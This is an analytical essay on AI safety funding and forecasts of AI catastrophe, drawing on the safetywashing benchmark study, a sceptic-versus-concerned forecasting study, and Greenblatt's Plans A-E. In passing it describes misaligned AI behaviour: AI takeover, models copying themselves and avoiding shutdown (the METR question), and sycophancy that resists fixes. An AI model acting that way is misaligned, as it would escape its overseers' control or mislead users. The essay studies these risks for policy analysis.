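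This explains the automated study's success and its limits. Its agents worked on faults that people already knew how to measure. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, so experienced people may now be more useful for deciding what to measure than for suggesting fixes.

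### Effort that misses the danger

Some work labeled safety research mainly makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by comparing how 26 chat models ranked on capability tests and on safety tests. Two popular tests of how well a model satisfies users, which developers often present as measures of alignment, correlated with general capability at 79% and 62%. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so these "alignment" tests measured capability nearly as well as the capability tests did. About half of the safety tests in the study had a similar problem.

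The correlation could arise partly because developers with the most capable models also do the most safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two tests still had a 64% correlation with capability among base models, which have not had chat training.

A safety property that improves with capability still matters, but it probably needs little dedicated funding, because developers will improve it anyway as they build better products. Funding can do more for problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable. In the 2024 data, the more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Sycophancy was also the hardest fault for Chen and colleagues' agents to fix.

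Ren and colleagues blame mislabelling partly on companies that want good publicity and researchers who want grants. The second motive is likely to grow now that donors' budgets are tripling. In the returns model, wasting half of all effort lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points whatever the size of the budget. The loss is greater if the wasted half speeds up capability, because that leaves less time for the remaining safety work.

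One remedy is to require that a method make the same model safer without making it more capable. Chen and colleagues' study largely does this, since it compares each model with itself and rejects methods that clearly damage its abilities. Ren and colleagues doubted that such a norm would survive once companies began to compete on a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend stating results as probabilities and showing how a score relates to real-world harm.

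A weak test can do more damage than no test if people trust it too much. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous systems and passes every safe one. A system that passes still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. If its developer believes the test catches 95% of dangerous systems, the developer will put the chance at about 1%. The developer might then release a system it would have held back if it had known the true figure or never run the test.

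### If the problem is very easy or very hard

At one end of the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to make AI safe much as they have made other powerful technologies safe, through gradual use, repair and regulation. At the other, Yudkowsky thinks no realistic safety programme will succeed in the time available, and has called for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI.

Both views imply that tripling safety budgets would change the odds of catastrophe very little. If ordinary engineering is enough, companies will pay for most of it anyway to keep their products working. If the problem is far too hard, tripling the money won't solve it, and only a long halt could give people enough time. The case for extra spending therefore rests almost entirely on the possibility that the difficulty is somewhere in between.

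The training experiments support the optimists on faults that people can measure, since a small amount of well-chosen data removed most of the misbehaviour that researchers tested for. They provide much less evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure, or about systems that can tell when someone is testing them. Pessimists expect the fatal failure to come from one of these, so they can accept every result in Chen and colleagues' table without changing their minds. A method that reliably found faults that a separate team had hidden in a model, and kept working as models became more capable, would be stronger evidence against their view.

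Spending more now makes sense even without knowing which of these views is right. Suppose someone puts 30% on the problem being easy, 30% on it being out of reach, and 40% on it taking between $1 billion and $1 trillion of total effort. Raising total effort from $5 billion to $15 billion would then add about 6 points to the chance of success, and lower the risk by about 3 points if failure led to catastrophe half the time. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a reduction of only 1 in 65,000 would justify spending $10 billion. The spending would therefore be worthwhile even if these invented figures overstated the reduction a thousandfold.

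## Forecasts of catastrophe at different levels of response

Some forecasters have estimated how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if people responded well. Their estimates range from no reduction to about 90%, partly because they had very different responses in mind.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on 22 people who tried, in April and May 2023, to work out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists whose short-term forecasts have proved accurate. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI, were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

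The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction, or a period of at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fed would not count.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
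| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| By 2100 such AI exists but is not widely used | 20% | 4% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

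Each group could state the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason their forecasts differed so much. The forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The sceptics then put the risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the sceptics' optimism therefore comes from expecting the danger later. If it takes centuries to arrive, people have far longer to notice it and respond.

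The sceptics were also five times as likely to expect that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used. This could happen because people agree to hold it back or because the systems cost too much to run.

### Will people respond well enough?

Most of the written disagreement about the risk was about how far AI would advance by 2100, how often it would develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, how hard it would still be to do so, and whether people would respond adequately.

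The sceptics expected AI safety to get plenty of attention by default, and thought governments were usually effective at regulation. One compared society to an immune system, and said that if an AI did something harmful by 2030, this would not by itself raise their forecast, because people would act on it. The same sceptic admitted to being less worried than safety researchers partly because the researchers' own worry would lead them to make progress.

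The concerned group answered that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. One participant also cited the incentive assumed in the models of racing companies, that a company keeps the rewards of success while everyone shares the risk. Another feared that powerful AI models would soon spread to less responsible developers.

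News about politics changed some forecasts during the study. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern made a slowdown look more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that at least the European Union and the United States would probably adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The European Union has since done so on paper, but the United States revoked its only AI rule in January 2025 and has not replaced it with a binding one. This gave anyone who had lowered their forecast in 2023 for these reasons grounds to raise it again.

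A forecaster can expect a poor response and still think catastrophe unlikely. In one recorded call, a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake was asked whether people would invent the necessary safeguards in time. Blake did not know, and suspected the result would be haphazard and only partly effective. Wesley, from the concerned group, could not see how that view was consistent with a risk of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for many possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley accepted that the future was unpredictable but asked why nearly all of the unforeseen outcomes should be good.

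### What particular responses would change

Participants also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how high the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if each one did. Five of the questions were about responses to AI, or a slowdown that such a response might cause.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
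| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US rules require testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| An AI safety body includes the US and China and has over $20 million | 25% | 17% / 22% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| AI regulation passes | 36% | 18% / 28% | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
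| Companies' yearly AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% / 26% | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% |

The concerned group thought required testing was the most likely response, with an 80% chance, but five of the seven members who answered would not have changed their forecasts if it happened. This may be because the question did not specify that anyone could stop a system that failed its test. An enforced pause would have more than halved the group's median risk forecast, but the group gave it only a 5% chance.

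All 11 concerned participants would lower their forecasts if the regulation in the third row passed. Six sceptics would too, and the other five would not. Each group's median would fall by a similar proportion, about 35% for the concerned group and 29% for the sceptics. The groups disagreed far more about the size of the risk than about what share of it would remain after regulation.

They could agree that the risk called for action without agreeing on its size. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

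Expectations about regulation explain very little of the gap between the groups. The sceptics thought regulation somewhat more likely, but the median concerned participant, if certain it would pass, would still put the risk at 18%, about 180 times the sceptics' figure. By the researchers' measure, finding out in 2030 whether it had passed would close 0.05% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would close only about 5%. That question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

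The researchers concluded that differing views about society's response drive the disagreement. If they are right, those views must differ mostly on what happens after 2030 or on whether the response works. A law passed by 2030 is weak evidence of how well governments will control much stronger systems in 2060.

The figures for "if not" are less direct than the others, because participants never gave them. The researchers worked them out from the other answers:

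P(catastrophe | no regulation) = [P(catastrophe) − P(regulation) × P(catastrophe | regulation)] / [1 − P(regulation)]

If someone puts the overall risk at 25%, the chance of regulation at 36% and the risk with regulation at 18%, their risk without regulation must be (25 − 0.36 × 18) / 0.64, or about 29%. With an overall risk of 22%, it would be about 24%. A small change in a rough overall estimate can thus remove almost half of the apparent benefit of regulation.

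### Why a deadly warning can lower a forecast

Participants also answered a question about "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. They spent about ten minutes on one version of the question and about an hour on another.

| Group and version | Would raise / lower / keep their forecast | Median risk if it happens / if not |
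| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, ten minutes | 6 / 1 / 1 | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| Sceptics, one hour | 8 / 2 / 1 | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Concerned, ten minutes | 6 / 2 / 0 | 37% / 23% |
| Concerned, one hour | 3 / 4 / 0 | 17% / 23% |

Such events would make most sceptics more worried, because they expected AI to remain fairly harmless until at least 2030 and expected people to deal with early signs of trouble. A second, deadlier event would suggest that people had failed to fix what caused the first. The sceptics put the chance of this at about one in 400.

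The concerned group already believed that AI was dangerous, so they would learn less about that from the events. But it might be news to them that people got a clear warning while they could still act on it. Their comments on the question about METR show the same tension. One added ten percentage points to their estimate of the risk because dangerous abilities by 2030 would mean stronger systems were coming sooner. Another became slightly less worried, because testers good enough to find such abilities by then might also catch later ones. A third expected both a better chance of an adequate policy response and less time to carry it out, and did not know which would matter more.

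The concerned group's median moved in opposite directions in the two versions of the question. People may have thought of the political response only when they had an hour, but the change could also come from chance differences in who answered. Only seven concerned participants completed the longer version, so its median is one person's answer. We can't conclude from this that deadly accidents would make the world safer, or even that worried experts think so.

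### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups is wider than that between typical forecasters and typical experts. They recruited sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in a larger tournament the year before, and concerned participants they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. In that tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The sceptics' median in the later study was below both figures, at 0.12%, and the concerned group's was above both, at 20%.

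Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and their record on AI is less impressive. In the tournament, they expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Underestimating progress in mathematics does not show that the superforecasters are wrong to think extinction very unlikely.

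Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about what the lack of agreement meant. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with the past, while sceptics could point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to be an exception.

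This is a good reason to doubt the concerned group's higher numbers, but a weaker reason to accept the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Even a few per cent chance that a long argument is right makes the risk many times higher than that. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the concerned group a 5% chance of being right about the danger and otherwise accepts the sceptics' figure. The combined risk is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, which is roughly nine times the sceptics' figure.

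### Five plans and two numbers

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes levels of response broader than a single law. It ranks five plans by the political will they need and the time they leave for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About ten years, with slow and controlled progress in AI |
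| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company uses its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Rosenberg and colleagues, because Greenblatt counts takeovers that people survive, which usually would not have counted in their study. His figures are also one person's forecasts, with no sceptics' forecasts to compare them with.

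The risk is 68 percentage points higher under Plan E than under Plan A, so moving 20 percentage points of probability from E to A would lower the total risk by 0.20 × 68, or 13.6 points. But that would require rival countries to cooperate for a decade in worlds where almost nobody would otherwise try. A more realistic change would move the world up by one plan, such as from E to D. The four steps from E to A lower the risk by an average of 17 points each, so moving 20 points of probability up one step would lower the total risk by 3.4 points on average, although some steps may lower it much more than others.

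That is close to what the concerned group's answers imply for single measures. If their figures described the effect of regulation, making it 20 points more likely would lower the risk by about 2 points. For an enforced six-month pause, the reduction would be about 2.6 points. Greenblatt's difference between best and worst is much larger mainly because it compares a decade of cooperation with almost no effort, a gap no single measure could close.

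Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This makes sense if one of those plans is the probable outcome, since improving it can be worth more than pursuing a much safer plan that governments are unlikely to adopt. A few months' difference in the length of a lead also matters a great deal. The project in the previous section that needed six months of experiments run one after another would fit into a nine-month lead but not a two-month one. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 totalled about 25 days, less than half the shortest lead under Plan C, though a pause in one company's training is not the same as a lead over its rivals.

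A company with a short lead would also have to rely on AI for the remaining safety work. Under Plan C, it would hand over this work quickly, perhaps with crude methods. The risk would then depend on whether people could spot mistakes in the AI's research, which Bowkis and colleagues consider hard even when the AI is honest.

### If safety work barely grows

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, wrote *Success without dignity* partly in answer to Yudkowsky. He thought there was a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities focused on existential risk from AI hardly grew in size or influence and had no surprising breakthroughs. By contrast, his two earlier stories of how people might avoid a catastrophe both relied on a leading AI company and a standards organisation making many good choices.

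Karnofsky and Greenblatt could both be right. Greenblatt's 75% risk of takeover under Plan E leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it, which most people would call nontrivial, though not safe. Karnofsky's claim is incompatible only with the view that the world is almost certain to fail unless somebody carries out an excellent plan.

This affects whether modest efforts are worthwhile. If there is already some chance of success, a better test or a few more months can add to it even when other efforts fail. If success required a dozen separate measures to work and most were unlikely to, improving one of them would achieve very little.

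The future Karnofsky described, with hardly any growth in safety work, has also become less likely, because the AI safety workforce and donations have both grown quickly. He gives some reason for comfort about that future, but he does not address whether the growth that followed was enough.

### When a law looks effective but is not

A forecast of the risk "if regulation passes" differs from a forecast of how regulation would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants gave the first kind of forecast, taking into account everything they could infer about the world in 2030 from the passage of a new law. They therefore draw few conclusions about whether the events in their questions would be good or bad in themselves.

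An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the difference can be. Suppose governments are capable in half of possible futures and incapable in the rest. The risk of catastrophe is 14% under capable governments and 36% under incapable ones, whether or not they regulate AI. Capable governments regulate AI 58% of the time, and incapable ones 14% of the time.

| | How often | Average risk |
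| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation passes | 36% | 18% |
| Regulation does not pass | 64% | 29% |

These numbers nearly match the concerned group's medians, even though regulation has no effect on risk in this example. Regulation passes mostly where governments are already good at managing danger, so it appears to cause safety that would exist without it. If a campaign got the same law passed under an incapable government, the risk would stay at 36%.

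The bias can also hide a real benefit of strong responses, because they may be more common where the danger is greater. For example, the researchers point out that the United States might pass rules because AI had developed in alarming ways.

Participants' answers about very fast economic growth show that they treated events as evidence about the risk. They were asked how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would raise their forecasts, eight would lower them and four would not change them. One member of the concerned group would become less worried because humanity would have survived a year with extremely capable AI. The growth would not reduce the danger, but it would be evidence that people had kept such systems under control.

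Greenblatt's plans have the same problem. Governments that reach Plan A have shown they can cooperate, which would probably help with other dangers too. They may also have reached Plan A because something went badly wrong.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows that second path. *Introducing Plan A* explains that several shocks, such as the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, convince the US government that it is losing control. The government also fears that China will keep going if America slows down alone, so it seeks joint regulation. Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Kokotajlo describes the result as a verified deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

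A reviewer of the scenario, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, thinks the world is roughly on course for alarms frightening enough to produce an agreement of this kind, but worries about how long a comparable deal on nuclear weapons took. If the reviewer is right about the alarms, a forecast of the risk "if the US and China make a deal" has to include the danger that drove them to it. So the deal could be well worth making even if that forecast were higher than today's.

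Forecasters could better estimate a law's effect on the risk of catastrophe by comparing the risk if a bill such as the SAFE AI Act passed the Senate by one vote with the risk if it failed by one vote. The state of AI, the public mood and the quality of the government would be almost the same in both cases, so the law would account for most of the difference between the two estimates.
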